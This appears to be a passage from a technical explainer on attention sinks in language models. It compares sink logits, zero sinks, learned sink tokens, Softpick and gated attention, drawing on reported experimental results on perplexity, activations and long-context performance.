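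Xiao and colleagues compared two of the designs by training three small language models from scratch under identical settings. One had ordinary softmax, one had the zero sink and one had a learned sink token. All three had 160 million parameters and followed the recipe of Pythia-160M, an open research model, for 143,000 steps with smaller batches. Xiao and colleagues then ran each model over the first book of PG19 with a cache of 1,024 positions, and varied how many positions from the start of the stream they kept permanently. Perplexity came out as follows:

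| First positions kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 27.87 | 18.49 | 18.05 | 18.05 |
| Zero sink | 29,214 | 19.90 | 18.27 | 18.01 |
| Learned sink token | 1,235 | 18.01 | 18.01 | 18.02 |

With only the sink position kept, the model with the learned token already reaches its best perplexity, while the other two need one to three more tokens to reach theirs. With four positions kept, the three models are within 0.04 of one another. The learned token therefore let one position serve as the sink instead of several, but it didn't improve prediction of streamed text. The attention maps are consistent with this, since the model with the sink token attended to it in every layer and gave the other early tokens less attention than the ordinary model did.

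Training loss fell at a similar rate with and without the learned sink token, and the model with the token scored between 0.3 and 1.0 points higher on all seven standard benchmarks that Xiao and colleagues ran. Differences this small between single training runs could be chance, so the safe conclusion is that the token does not reduce quality.

A learned sink token makes the model more dependent on one position. The model's perplexity was 1,235 without its sink token, compared with 27.87 for the ordinary model without its first tokens. Serving software therefore has to put the sink token at the start of every text and never drop it.

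### Why adding 1 did not replace the other sinks

Xiao and colleagues conclude that the model with the zero sink still relied on other early tokens. How strongly it relied on them depends on whether the added 1 counts as the one position kept, which they don't specify. It probably does, judging by the first column, because a model that still had the 1 in its denominator should not do a thousand times worse than a model that never had it. The perplexity of 29,214 therefore probably comes from removing the 1. On this reading, 19.90 is the perplexity with the added 1 and no real first token. That is about 10% worse than the model's best, and keeping one real token closes most of the gap.

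Xiao and colleagues do not explain why the gap remains, but the formula points to a reason. The zero sink's score is 0 for every query, and the model cannot raise it. To put 90% of its attention there, a head has to push the scores of all the real tokens far enough below zero. If $n$ tokens have equal scores $s$, the condition is $n e^{s} = 1/9$, or

$$s = -\ln(9n).$$

That is −4.5 for 10 tokens and −9.1 for 1,023, so the head has to keep lowering its scores as the text grows. Using the first token as a sink is easier, since the head only has to raise one score. The learned sink token has the same advantage, because its key can point in the same direction as any query that has no relevant match. It also has a value, so a head can use it to add a constant to every token, which a zero sink cannot do.

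Despite this difficulty, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) later got much stronger results with the same formula in *From Attention to Activation*. They trained two GPT-2-style models that differed only in whether the denominator had the added 1. The first token received 46% of all attention with ordinary softmax and 4% with the added 1. It was the most-attended token for 53% of query-head pairs in the ordinary model and 2% in the other. Perplexity barely changed, going from 22.9 to 22.7 with the added 1 at 130 million parameters, and from 17.4 to 17.2 in a Llama-style model of the same size.

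The two groups measured different things, so their results may be compatible. A model can give its first token only 4% of its attention on average and still have a few heads that work worse when that token is removed. Kaul and colleagues did not test streaming, and Xiao and colleagues did not report the zero-sink model's attention shares.

In Kaul and colleagues' results, the share of query-head pairs in which the first token ranks highest falls from 65% to 3.3%. They describe this instead as a fall in the proportion of attention on the first token, and Su and colleagues repeat that description in their survey. The numbers come from a model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained with a new optimiser as well as the new softmax. Kaul and colleagues never tested the added 1 on its own at 350 million parameters or above.

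Kaul and colleagues also changed the optimiser because the zero sink left some extreme activations in place. In the 130-million-parameter GPT-2-style model, the zero sink cut the average largest activation at the first token from about 7,000 to 1,100, but at the other tokens only from 1,015 to 967. They trace the remaining extreme activations to Adam, the standard optimiser, which keeps separate running statistics for each parameter. Their OrthoAdam keeps these statistics in a randomly rotated coordinate system, so that no single channel of the hidden state builds up large values. With both changes, storing the 1.4-billion-parameter model's weights in 4 bits raised its perplexity only from 13.3 to 13.6, while the standard model's rose from 13.4 to about 3,578. The Llama-style model was much less affected by 4-bit storage, and its perplexity rose from 17.4 to 21.5 without either change.

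Key-value biases also have a mixed record on massive activations. Su and colleagues report that the biases removed both sinks and massive activations in experiments by Sun, Chen and colleagues. *Softpick* (Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji, 2025) cites a wider comparison by Owen and colleagues, which found the method unreliable against massive activations.

### A sink logit is a gate on the head

A sink logit looks like a small correction to the softmax, but it does exactly the same thing as a gate that turns the head's whole output up or down. Write $\Lambda_i$ for the logsumexp of the real tokens' scores, $\Lambda_i = \ln \sum_l e^{s_{il}}$, which behaves like a smooth version of the largest score. Let $a_{ij}$ be the ordinary softmax weights, $\tilde a_{ij}$ the weights with a sink logit, and $\sigma$ the sigmoid function. Then

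$$\begin{aligned}
\tilde a_{ij} &= \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b} + e^{\Lambda_i}} \\
&= \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{\Lambda_i}} \cdot \frac{e^{\Lambda_i}}{e^{b} + e^{\Lambda_i}} \\
&= a_{ij}\,\sigma(\Lambda_i - b).
\end{aligned}$$

The gate value $\sigma(\Lambda_i - b)$ doesn't depend on $j$, so it factors out of the sum over values. The head computes its ordinary softmax output and multiplies it by this value, which is between 0 and 1. The result is close to zero when $\Lambda_i$ is well below $b$ and close to the ordinary output when $\Lambda_i$ is well above $b$.

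Take a head with $b = 3$ and three real tokens:

| Scores | $\Lambda$ | Weights under softmax | Gate | Weights with the sink logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, −1 | 1.41 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.11, 0.04, 0.02 |
| 6, 0, −1 | 6.00 | 0.997, 0.002, 0.001 | 0.95 | 0.950, 0.002, 0.001 |

Real tokens receive 17% of the attention in the first row, where nothing matches well, and 95% in the second, where one token matches strongly.

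The gate also depends on the absolute level of the scores, which softmax ignores. With a sink logit of 3, scores of 2, 1 and 0 leave 36% of the attention on real tokens, while scores of −98, −99 and −100 leave practically none. A head can therefore attend to nothing by giving every token a low score.

The other designs fit the same pattern. For a key-value bias, the trained number $b$ gives way to a score that depends on the query, and the extra value fills the part that the gate removes:

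$$o_i = g_i \sum_{j} a_{ij} v_j + (1 - g_i)\,v', \qquad g_i = \sigma\!\left(\Lambda_i - \frac{q_i \cdot k'}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right).$$

The same equation describes a learned sink token, with key $k_0$ and value $v_0$. Setting the extra score and value to zero gives the zero sink, so Miller's formula has a sink logit fixed at $b = 0$.

### What one number per head cannot do

Without $v'$, a head with a sink logit can output almost nothing, but it cannot use the attention assigned to the sink to add a constant vector. A head that used the first token to add the same vector at every position would have to keep using a real token for this, or the model would have to produce that vector elsewhere.

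gpt-oss is a partial exception. By default, Hugging Face's version of the model adds a trained bias vector $c$ to every value. Under ordinary softmax, the weights add up to 1, so the head always adds the full $c$ to its output. With a sink logit, it adds $g_i c$, which varies from token to token. Attention to the sink therefore changes the output by removing part of a fixed vector.

The other limit is that the gate's only input is the attention scores. MIT HAN Lab describes OpenAI's scalar as the same for all tokens regardless of content, unlike a learned sink token, which can match each query differently. That is true of $b$, but the gate value still differs between tokens, because each token's query produces different scores. If an earlier token matches the current query strongly, the gate opens, even if the current token has no use for what the head would add. To close the gate, the head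 must change its queries or keys, which also determine where it attends when it is active. A key bias makes closing the gate slightly less dependent on where the head attends, since the query also sets the sink's own score. Gated attention removes this dependence by computing the gate from the current token's hidden state.

The effect of a fixed $b$ also depends on the length of the text. If $n$ irrelevant tokens all have a score of 0 and $b$ is 3, the gate value is $n/(n + 20.1)$, which is 0.33 for 10 tokens, 0.83 for 100 and 0.98 for 1,000. The head lets more through as irrelevant text accumulates, unless its scores fall to compensate. This matters less in gpt-oss's windowed layers (every second layer), where a token can attend to at most the latest 128 tokens. The sink logit is especially useful there, because tokens further into the text can't attend to the first token and so can't use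 it as a sink.

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, ran into this limit at a million tokens. They trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to name the one relevant document among thousands in its input. With 500 documents, 91% of the output of a key attention layer came from the relevant document. With 10,000 documents, only 1% did, although the output was just 36% smaller. Irrelevant documents made up most of the denominator, so the layer mainly passed on an average of them.

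Adding a sink logit to each layer raised the share of correct answers on a set of web-search questions from 0.2% to 2.5%, but made the model worse at most of the sizes tested on a task that depends on matching exact words. By the gate identity, a sink logit scales the whole mixture of values without changing the proportions within it, so the relevant document's share of the head's output stays as small as before. Gollapudi and colleagues had more success multiplying the scores by a factor proportional to the logarithm of the number of documents, which widens the gap between the best match and the rest. This raised the share of correct answers on the web-search questions to about 17%, close to the 20.2% of a conventional search model. Unlike in gpt-oss, all the heads of a layer shared one sink logit, but a separate logit for each head would also leave the proportions within each head unchanged.

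### The cost in serving code

The sink logit adds almost no arithmetic and nothing to the cache, but standard attention software has no way to include it. PyTorch, the library most models run on, has a built-in attention function called SDPA that takes queries, keys and values and returns the finished output. The sink logits have to join the scores before the softmax, so Hugging Face does not support gpt-oss with SDPA and directs users to Flash Attention or Flex Attention instead.

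Flex Attention lets a developer supply a function that modifies scores, but this function handles one score at a time and cannot add a new entry to the denominator. Hugging Face's code therefore computes attention without the sink, then corrects the result using the logsumexp values that Flex Attention returns. By the derivation above, the correction is a multiplication by $\sigma(\Lambda_i - b)$. It needs only one extra number per head and token, regardless of the text's length.

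Software that ignored the sink logits would run without raising an error but give wrong results. For example, a head whose gate should be 0.17 would produce an output about six times too large. Dropping a sink token from the cache of an ordinary model distorts the output in the same way.

The zero sink is easier to serve. Any attention routine can handle it if the software adds an all-zero key and value to the cache. A learned sink token needs no change to the attention code, but the developer must add it to every training text and the server must add it to every prompt.

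MIT HAN Lab calls the scalar easier to fit into existing architectures. That is true of the code, but it does not mean a developer can add one to a finished model. Su and colleagues note that learned biases and modified softmax functions both require training from scratch, because sinks are already built into the parameters of a model trained with ordinary softmax.

### Functions that return exact zeros

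A sink logit lets the weights on real tokens shrink towards zero without reaching it. Other researchers have replaced softmax with functions that can give a token a weight of exactly zero. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* reports that, in one-layer models trained on its trigger task, ReLU attention was about as accurate as softmax and gave the first position almost no weight.

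Clipped softmax, an early version of the idea for full-size transformers, came out of research on quantization. Su and colleagues trace it to *Quantizable Transformers*, a 2023 paper. It stretches the softmax weights to a slightly wider range and cuts off whatever falls outside 0 and 1:

$$a_{ij} = \text{clip}\big((\zeta - \gamma)\,\text{softmax}(s_i)_j + \gamma,\; 0,\; 1\big), \qquad \zeta \geq 1,\ \gamma \leq 0.$$

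With $\zeta = 1.1$ and $\gamma = -0.1$, for example, any weight below about 0.083 becomes zero. A head can then do nothing by spreading its attention evenly over a few dozen tokens, so it needs no sink. Su and colleagues report that models trained this way had much smaller outliers at similar task performance. Sigmoid attention, which Gu and colleagues tested in models of up to a billion parameters, also removes the requirement that attention weights sum to one, although its weights approach zero without reaching it.

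Softpick is the most thoroughly tested of the functions that return zeros. For scores $x_1, \dots, x_N$ it computes

$$\text{Softpick}(x)_i = \frac{\max(e^{x_i} - 1,\ 0)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \lvert e^{x_j} - 1 \rvert}.$$

Subtracting 1 from each exponential gives a negative number whenever the score is below zero, and the maximum in the numerator sets those weights to exactly zero. Scores of 1, 0 and −1 give weights of 0.73, 0 and 0, which add up to less than 1 because the last token still counts in the denominator. If every score is negative, every weight is zero and the head adds nothing.

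Zuhri and colleagues also tried a softmax without the absolute value in the denominator, which ignores negative scores and divides by the sum of the rest. Its weights still add up to 1 whenever any score is positive, and 26% of its heads still had sinks after a short training run. It also scored worse on most benchmarks. Tokens with negative scores affected neither the numerator nor the denominator, so they received no gradient, and the researchers suspect that heads became inactive and could not recover. Keeping negative scores in the denominator restores some of that gradient.

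The Softpick experiments used Llama-style models of two sizes, each trained with softmax and with Softpick. The smaller pair was trained on 52 billion tokens of web text and the larger pair on 104 billion.

| | Softmax, 340M | Softpick, 340M | Softmax, 1.8B | Softpick, 1.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads with a first-token sink | 63.4% | 0% | 15.0% | 0% |
| Attention weights that are exactly zero | 4.5% | 99.3% | 4.3% | 95.6% |
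| Easy ARC science questions correct | 60.4% | 61.1% | 72.7% | 68.6% |
| Last word of a passage predicted (LAMBADA) | 36.3% | 36.2% | 49.4% | 43.5% |
| Perplexity per word, Wikipedia text | 23.9 | 24.3 | 15.1 | 17.9 |

The sinks disappear at both model sizes. The few zeros under softmax are numbers too small for the computer to represent. The measure somewhat overstates Softpick's effect, since weights that add up to less than 1 automatically give the first token a smaller share, but Zuhri and colleagues' attention maps show no sinks either. The largest activation in the smaller model fell from 240 to about 45 in magnitude.

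Softpick matches softmax only in the smaller model. At 340 million parameters, their final training losses differ by 0.004 and their benchmark scores are about the same. At 1.8 billion, the losses differ by 0.12 and Softpick scores lower on every benchmark.

In a test of finding a passkey in a long text, Softpick did worse than softmax despite its cleaner attention maps. At about 2,000 tokens it found the key 91% of the time, against 97% for softmax, and at about 4,200 tokens 66.5%, against 70.5%. One of the two explanations Zuhri and colleagues offer is that, under Softpick's formula, irrelevant tokens with negative scores reduce the relevant token's weight. If the relevant token has a score of 3 and the others have −1, its weight is 0.75 with 10 other tokens but 0.03 with 1,000.

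The other explanation is dead heads. When all of a head's scores for a token are negative, the derivative of Softpick is also zero, so that token provides no gradient to reactivate the head. Zuhri and colleagues counted a head as dead if its output was practically zero for at least 95% of tokens. In the 1.8-billion-parameter model, 43% of heads were dead after 10,000 steps and 21% at the end of training. In the smaller model, the figures were 17% and 9%. Switching off the dead heads raised the smaller model's perplexity from 26 to 65, so those heads were important for the few tokens where they were active. In the larger model, perplexity rose only from 20.9 to 21.5, so about a fifth of its heads were contributing almost nothing, which looks like wasted capacity. A sink logit avoids this problem because its gate never closes completely, so some gradient always gets through.

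Softpick's benefit for quantization also depends on model size. When the smaller models were stored in 3 bits with one common method, Softpick had a perplexity of 30.2 on Wikipedia text and softmax had 35.5 (lower is better), although softmax was slightly better at full precision. At 1.8 billion parameters and 3 bits, with another method, softmax had the lower perplexity, 19.2 compared with 21.8 for Softpick. At 2 bits with that second method, Softpick had the lower perplexity at both sizes, but neither model was usable.

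Zuhri and colleagues also trained the 340-million-parameter model with several competing designs, for 10,000 steps each:

| Attention | Heads with a first-token sink | Largest activation (magnitude) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 34.9% | 271 |
| Zero sink | 16.4% | 84 |
| Sink logit, as in gpt-oss | 8.8% | 107 |
| Gated attention | 2.0% | 49 |
| Softpick | 0.0% | 59 |

In these runs, the zero sink halves the number of sinks, a weaker effect than Kaul and colleagues found. Letting the model learn the constant halves the number again, which fits the argument that a score fixed at 0 is hard for heads to use. But the runs were too short for benchmarks, and the sinks were still forming. The ordinary model had sinks in 35% of its heads at this point and in 63% after ten times as many steps, so the other designs' figures might also have risen with longer training.

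No results from models larger than 1.8 billion parameters support Softpick. Zuhri and colleagues think longer training might help, because the number of dead heads was still falling when they stopped, but they have not tested this. Su and colleagues' 2026 survey cites only the results from the smaller model. Speed is less of an obstacle because Zuhri and colleagues worked out a version of FlashAttention for Softpick, though each serving system would have to adopt it. OpenAI trained a 117-billion-parameter model with sink logits on trillions of tokens, which shows that the design works at scale. OpenAI published no comparison with an otherwise identical softmax model, so we don't know whether sink logits outperform softmax at that scale.

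## Gated attention

A sink logit can turn off a head only through the attention scores, which also determine where the head attends. Gated attention separates these functions by multiplying the head's output by a number between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the current token's hidden state. *Quantizable Transformers* tried a gate on small models in 2023, but Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), most of whom work on Alibaba's Qwen models, ran the first broad comparison at the scale of modern language models in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*. NeurIPS (2025), a leading machine-learning conference, gave the paper one of its four best paper awards. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Qwen Wins "NeurIPS 2025 Best Paper Award"*, the selection committee calls the change easy to implement and expects it to be widely adopted.

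### What the gate computes

Let $o_i$ be a head's ordinary output for token $i$, the average of the values under the softmax weights. Let $x_i$ be the token's hidden state after the normalization step that precedes attention. The gated head passes on

$$\tilde o_i = g_i \odot o_i, \qquad g_i = \sigma(W_g\, x_i),$$

where $W_g$ is a trained matrix, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The gate sits after the weighted average and before the matrix that mixes the heads' outputs together. In the per-channel version, $g_i$ has one entry for each of the 128 numbers in a head's output. In the cheaper per-head version, it is a single number that scales the whole output.

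If $W_g x_i$ is −4 in a per-head gate, the gate value is 0.018 and the head adds almost nothing, regardless of what it attends to or how long the text is. But an attention sink with a fixed logit suppresses the head less as irrelevant text accumulates, because the added tokens take softmax weight from the sink.

A sink logit acts as a gate on its head, so a per-head gate is equivalent to a sink logit that changes with every token. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a language model that uses a per-head gate, states that the gate consistently outperformed fixed sink tokens. A per-channel gate is not equivalent to a sink logit, because it can scale each of a head's 128 channels by a different amount.

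*Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) notes that the softmax weights still sum to 1, because the gate acts after the softmax. First-token shares with and without a gate are therefore directly comparable, unlike those under Softpick. A gated head that has nothing to contribute can put its weights on any token, since a closed gate discards the result.

The gate acts only on the finished attention output, so engineers can keep their standard attention routines, and the key-value cache stays the same size. Qiu and colleagues report that the gate adds less than 2% to running time.

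### Where to put the gate

Qiu and colleagues ran their main experiments on mixture-of-experts models, in which the feed-forward block consists of many small networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The models had 15 billion parameters, with about 2.5 billion active for any one token, and were trained on 400 billion tokens in sequences of 4,096 tokens. The researchers also tested ordinary ("dense") models with 1.7 billion parameters, comparing over 30 variants in all.

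A gate adds parameters, and extra parameters alone can improve a model. The experiments therefore also included ungated models with more key-value heads, more query heads or more experts. The table shows each model's perplexity, averaged over test texts that include English, Chinese, code, mathematics and law, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| 15B model | Added parameters (millions) | Perplexity | MMLU |
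|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 0 | 6.026 | 58.79 |
| 8 key-value heads instead of 4 | 50 | 5.979 | 59.78 |
| 48 query heads instead of 32 | 201 | 5.953 | 58.45 |
| 4 more experts | 400 | 5.964 | 58.84 |
| Gate on head outputs, per channel | 201 | 5.761 | 60.82 |
| Gate on head outputs, per head | 1.6 | 5.792 | 60.05 |
| Gate on values, per channel | 25 | 5.820 | 59.17 |
| Gate on queries | 201 | 5.981 | 58.74 |
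| Gate on keys | 25 | 6.016 | 59.18 |
| Gate after the heads are mixed | 100 | 6.017 | 59.41 |

The per-channel gate on the head outputs adds 201 million parameters and lowers perplexity by 4.4%. Sixteen extra query heads add the same number of parameters but lower perplexity by 1.2%. The per-head gate achieves almost nine-tenths of the per-channel gate's improvement with less than a hundredth of its parameters, so the improvement comes from the gating, not the size of the gate's matrix.

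The benchmark results are less clear. The MMLU scores of the four ungated models differ by up to 1.3 points, so part of the gate's 2-point gain could be chance. On C-Eval, a test of knowledge in Chinese, the model with four more experts scored higher than the gated model, 63.19 to 62.20.

The choice of position matters for a reason that has nothing to do with sinks. In an ordinary head, the value matrix $W_V$ and the output matrix $W_O$ act one after the other with only averaging in between:

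$$\sum_j a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O.$$

The value matrix $W_V$ and the output matrix $W_O$ are two linear steps in a row, so they amount to a single linear step. Because a head's vectors are much shorter than the hidden state, this step has low rank and can carry only a small part of what the hidden state contains. A non-linear function between the two matrices makes the combination more expressive, and a gate on either the values or the head outputs provides one. A gate after $W_O$ doesn't, and it barely changed perplexity. It also can't switch off a single head, because $W_O$ has already mixed the heads' outputs together.

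Qiu and colleagues tested this explanation by putting other non-linear functions in the same place. Normalizing each head's output, which adds almost no parameters, lowered perplexity to 5.847, achieving about two-thirds of the gate's improvement. SiLU, a simple activation function, lowered it only to 5.975.

Two other versions of the gate also beat ordinary attention but did worse than the multiplying sigmoid. One adds the gate's output to the head's output instead of multiplying by it, and reached a perplexity of 5.821. The other replaces the sigmoid with SiLU, which has no upper limit, and reached 5.822.

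### What removes the sink

In the ordinary 15-billion-parameter model, the first token received 46.7% of all attention, averaged over layers, and 83% in layer 21. With the per-channel gate, these figures fell to 4.8% and 4%. The largest activation in each layer's output, averaged over layers, fell from 1,053 to 94.

The other variants show which property of the gate matters:

| Gate | Average gate value | First-token share | Average peak activation | Perplexity |
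|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| On outputs, per channel | 0.116 | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| On outputs, per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| On outputs, shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| On values | 0.221 | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| On outputs, the same for every token | 0.335 | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| On outputs, never below 0.5 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

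A head can do without a sink only if its output can be shut off for some tokens and not others. The last four gates all prevent this. The shared gate applies the same 128 numbers to every head, so it can't shut off one head alone. A gate on the values depends on the token the head reads from, so it scales that token's contribution equally for every later token. A fixed gate doesn't depend on the input, and a gate that never falls below 0.5 can at most halve an output. In all four cases, the sink stays above 30% or within a fraction of a point of it.

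The gate on the values also affects sinks and massive activations differently. It shrinks the activations to 125, almost as much as the best gate does, but leaves six times as much attention on the first token as that gate.

Qiu and colleagues also measured the size of the attention outputs. In the gated model, the average magnitude was 0.71 before the gate and 0.05 after it, which is close to the ordinary model's. So without a sink, the heads produce outputs about 14 times too large for the rest of the network, and the gate scales them down. This fits the no-op account, in which the sink in an ordinary model keeps most heads' outputs small most of the time.

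Sun, Canziani and colleagues ran similar ablations on their 7-billion-parameter models, which differ from the Qwen team's in architecture, data and training recipe. They report the proportion of heads with a sink rather than the first-token share, although the figures for the two teams' ordinary models happen to be nearly the same.

| Gate | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
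| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| From the current hidden state, per channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| From the current hidden state, per head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| From the current hidden state, one for all heads | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Fixed, per channel | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Fixed, per head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| From the token's position | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |
| From the token's original embedding | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |

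Again, only a gate that is separate for each head and computed from the current hidden state nearly eliminates sinks. The gate in the last row is computed from the original embedding, which identifies the word but holds no information about the text around it. This gate still leaves sinks in 31% of heads, so whether a head should be active depends on context. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that a sink works as a gate that responds to the input, and that a model stops forming sinks when it has an explicit gate.

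That leaves the question of whether the gate targets sinks or just shrinks everything. Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, call the Qwen team's explanation "largely phenomenological" and offer a mathematical one. Whatever a sink adds to the tokens is the same value vector every time, scaled by each token's weight on the sink. Across the whole text, this forms a single pattern that stands out from the background variation. Let $a$ be its strength, $s_i$ its relative size at token $i$ (with the squares adding up to 1) and $u$ its direction, a vector of length 1. Kim and colleagues prove that the gate reduces the pattern's energy from $a^2$ to

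$$a^2 \sum_i s_i^2\, \lVert g_i \odot u \rVert^2,$$

which can never exceed $a^2$. The reduction is largest when the gate is nearly closed at the tokens, and in the channels, where the pattern is strong.

They then compared the attention output before and after the gate in a one-billion-parameter gated Qwen model. Patterns that closely matched the sink kept 4.7% of their raw energy and other patterns kept 4.4%, so on this measure the gate shrinks everything about equally, by a factor of more than 20. After they rescaled each channel to remove this overall shrinkage, sink-like patterns kept 74% of their strength and the others kept 94.5%. When they replaced the per-channel gate with its average for each head, the gap nearly disappeared (96% against 99%).

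The per-channel gate seems to weaken sink-like patterns selectively, but this can't be the main reason sinks disappear. A per-head gate, which scales all of a head's channels equally, removes sinks nearly as well in both sets of ablations.

### How much removing the sink improves the model

The Qwen team's results suggest that most of the improvement in perplexity doesn't depend on removing the sink. With 30% of attention still on the first token, the shared gate achieves about 85% of the best gate's improvement, and the gate on the values achieves nearly 80%. The gate that never falls below 0.5 leaves the sink almost unchanged and still achieves about half. Much of this improvement probably comes from the non-linearity between the value and output matrices.

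The improvement also varies with the model. Qiu and colleagues narrowed the feed-forward blocks of their dense models to make room for the gate, so the gated and ungated versions had the same number of parameters. In the 28-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters, the gate lowered perplexity by 1.3% after 400 billion tokens of training. After 3.5 trillion tokens, it lowered perplexity by 0.8%, from 6.180 to 6.130, and raised MMLU by half a point. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found a gain of 1% at most. The largest of these gains, 4.4%, came from mixture-of-experts models that share each key-value head among eight query heads. This sharing makes the value-to-output step even less expressive, which may be why a non-linearity helps so much there.

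*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (Fu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) directly compares gates and sink logits in smaller models. The models have 0.6, 1 and 2 billion parameters and use ordinary attention, a sink logit as in gpt-oss, or a per-head gate. Each was trained on 20 tokens of educational web text per parameter. The table gives the average score over ten benchmarks. The last three columns are for models trained with an additional loss, explained below.

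| Attention | 0.6B | 1B | 2B | 0.6B, extra loss | 1B, extra loss | 2B, extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.54 | 42.59 | 45.46 | 40.82 | 43.35 | 46.83 |
| Sink logit | 40.31 | 43.27 | 46.35 | 41.11 | 43.75 | 46.50 |
| Gate | 40.43 | 42.69 | 46.30 | 41.35 | 43.98 | 47.70 |

With normal training, the sink logit is slightly ahead of the gate at 1 and 2 billion parameters, and the gate is slightly ahead at 0.6 billion. Both have higher average test scores than ordinary attention, but the margins are small. At 1 billion parameters, the sink-logit model scored 58% on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, while the ordinary model scored 47%. Without BoolQ, the ordinary model would have the higher average. At every size, the three designs are within 0.7% of one another in predicting held-out text.

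The extra loss addresses what Fu and colleagues call head collapse, in which a few heads in each layer account for most of the activity. It penalizes uneven activity across a layer's heads. They measure a head's activity by its average gate value. For ordinary attention and sink logits, this is the share of attention that doesn't go to the sink, since that share scales the output as an explicit gate does. The loss helped every model, and the gated ones most. Fu and colleagues conclude that gated attention performs best at all three sizes, but this holds only with the extra loss.

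They also propose a reason why a sink on a real token should make a model worse. To keep a high score on the first token, the queries have to stay close to its key, while the other tokens' keys have to stay away from it. That leaves less room to tell the other tokens apart, especially in long texts. Their evidence is two-dimensional projections of queries and keys, which show two separate clusters in ordinary models and a more even spread in models with sink logits or gates. The projections come from released models that were trained differently, so they don't isolate the effect of the sink. The small differences in the table suggest that any such harm is slight for models of this size.

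### Training at higher learning rates

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. A higher one can speed up training and make larger batches practical, but it also causes sudden jumps in the loss, and in the worst case the model diverges and never recovers. Qiu and colleagues trained 48-layer models with 1.7 billion parameters at their usual learning rate and at a higher one. The perplexities were as follows:

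| Attention | 400B tokens, rate 0.004 | 400B tokens, rate 0.008 | 1T tokens, rate 0.0053 | 1T tokens, rate 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.421 | 9.195 | 7.363 | diverged |
| Ordinary, with extra normalization | – | 7.407 | – | – |
| Gate, per channel | 7.288 | 7.325 | 7.101 | 7.078 |

The ordinary model got much worse at the doubled learning rate and failed altogether in the longer run, while the gated model trained normally each time. Extra normalization of each block's output before it joins the residual stream also let the ordinary model train at the higher rate, but with almost no gain over the usual one. The higher rate helped the gated model more on benchmarks than on perplexity. In the runs on 400 billion tokens, its MMLU score rose from 52.4 to 54.5 and its score on school mathematics problems from 32.4 to 36.6, though perplexity got slightly worse.

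Large values in the residual stream can't be the only reason the model fails to converge at the higher learning rate. They are a plausible cause because training uses 16-bit numbers, which represent very large values imprecisely, and both the gate and the extra normalization shrink the largest activations. Qiu and colleagues tested this by capping the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks at 300, and in another run at 100, before adding them to the residual stream. The model still failed to converge at that learning rate.

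In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, a follow-up by much of the same team, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that cutting off extreme values doesn't help because models use them to rescale everything else. Softmax and normalization both divide by a total, so one very large entry makes all the others smaller. Deleting the extreme values removes this way of rescaling. A gate rescales directly, so the model has less need for extreme values.

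In tests on models with 2 billion parameters, trained on 120 billion tokens, limiting activations to 100 or less without a gate made training diverge. A limit of 1,000 caused frequent loss spikes and a slightly higher final loss (1.970 against 1.964). With a gate, the model converged even with a limit of 10, at a loss of 1.960 against 1.957 without the limit. The gate also helped when a function that squashes each number separately replaced normalization. The ungated model then converged only at a learning rate of 0.0005, with a loss of 2.216, while the gated model converged at 0.002, with a loss of 2.041.

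In these models, the attention gate only reduced the largest activation from about 6,000 to 2,800. Some channels still had large values at nearly every token. Qiu, Huang and colleagues call these residual sinks and attribute them to the normalization layers, which a gate on attention doesn't replace. A second gate, placed after normalization, reduced the largest activation to 430 and the loss to 1.951.

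### Longer texts

The best-known claim for gated attention is that it helps with long texts. To test this, Qiu and colleagues took the 1.7-billion-parameter models that had trained on 3.5 trillion tokens in texts of 4,096. They raised the base of the rotary position encoding, which makes its angles change more slowly with distance, and trained both models on another 80 billion tokens in texts of 32,000. They then used YaRN, a method that adjusts the rotary encoding so that a model accepts longer texts without further training, to extend the limit to 128,000. RULER, the benchmark they used, tests whether a model can find and use information planted in a long text. The scores are percentages:

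| Text length (tokens) | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, trained to 32,000 | 88.89 | 85.88 | 83.15 | 79.50 | – | – |
| Gated, trained to 32,000 | 90.56 | 87.11 | 84.61 | 79.77 | – | – |
| Ordinary, extended with YaRN | 82.90 | 71.52 | 61.23 | 37.94 | 37.51 | 31.65 |
| Gated, extended with YaRN | 88.13 | 80.01 | 76.74 | 72.88 | 66.60 | 58.82 |

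Within the length the models trained on, the gate helps only a little. It adds between 1 and 2 points on shorter texts and 0.27 points at 32,000 tokens. Qiu and colleagues infer that sinks may not hurt long-context performance within the training length. The shrinking advantage also weighs against Fu and colleagues' argument that sinks crowd the queries and keys, which predicts that the gate helps more as the text gets longer.

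After the extension, the gated model scores 27 points higher at 128,000 tokens. Much of the gap comes from damage that the extension does to the ordinary model. On texts of 32,000 tokens, which both models had handled well before, the ordinary model lost 41.6 points and the gated model 6.9. The experiment shows that gated models lose much less performance when the position encoding is stretched this way, but not that a gate would help a model trained on long texts from the start.

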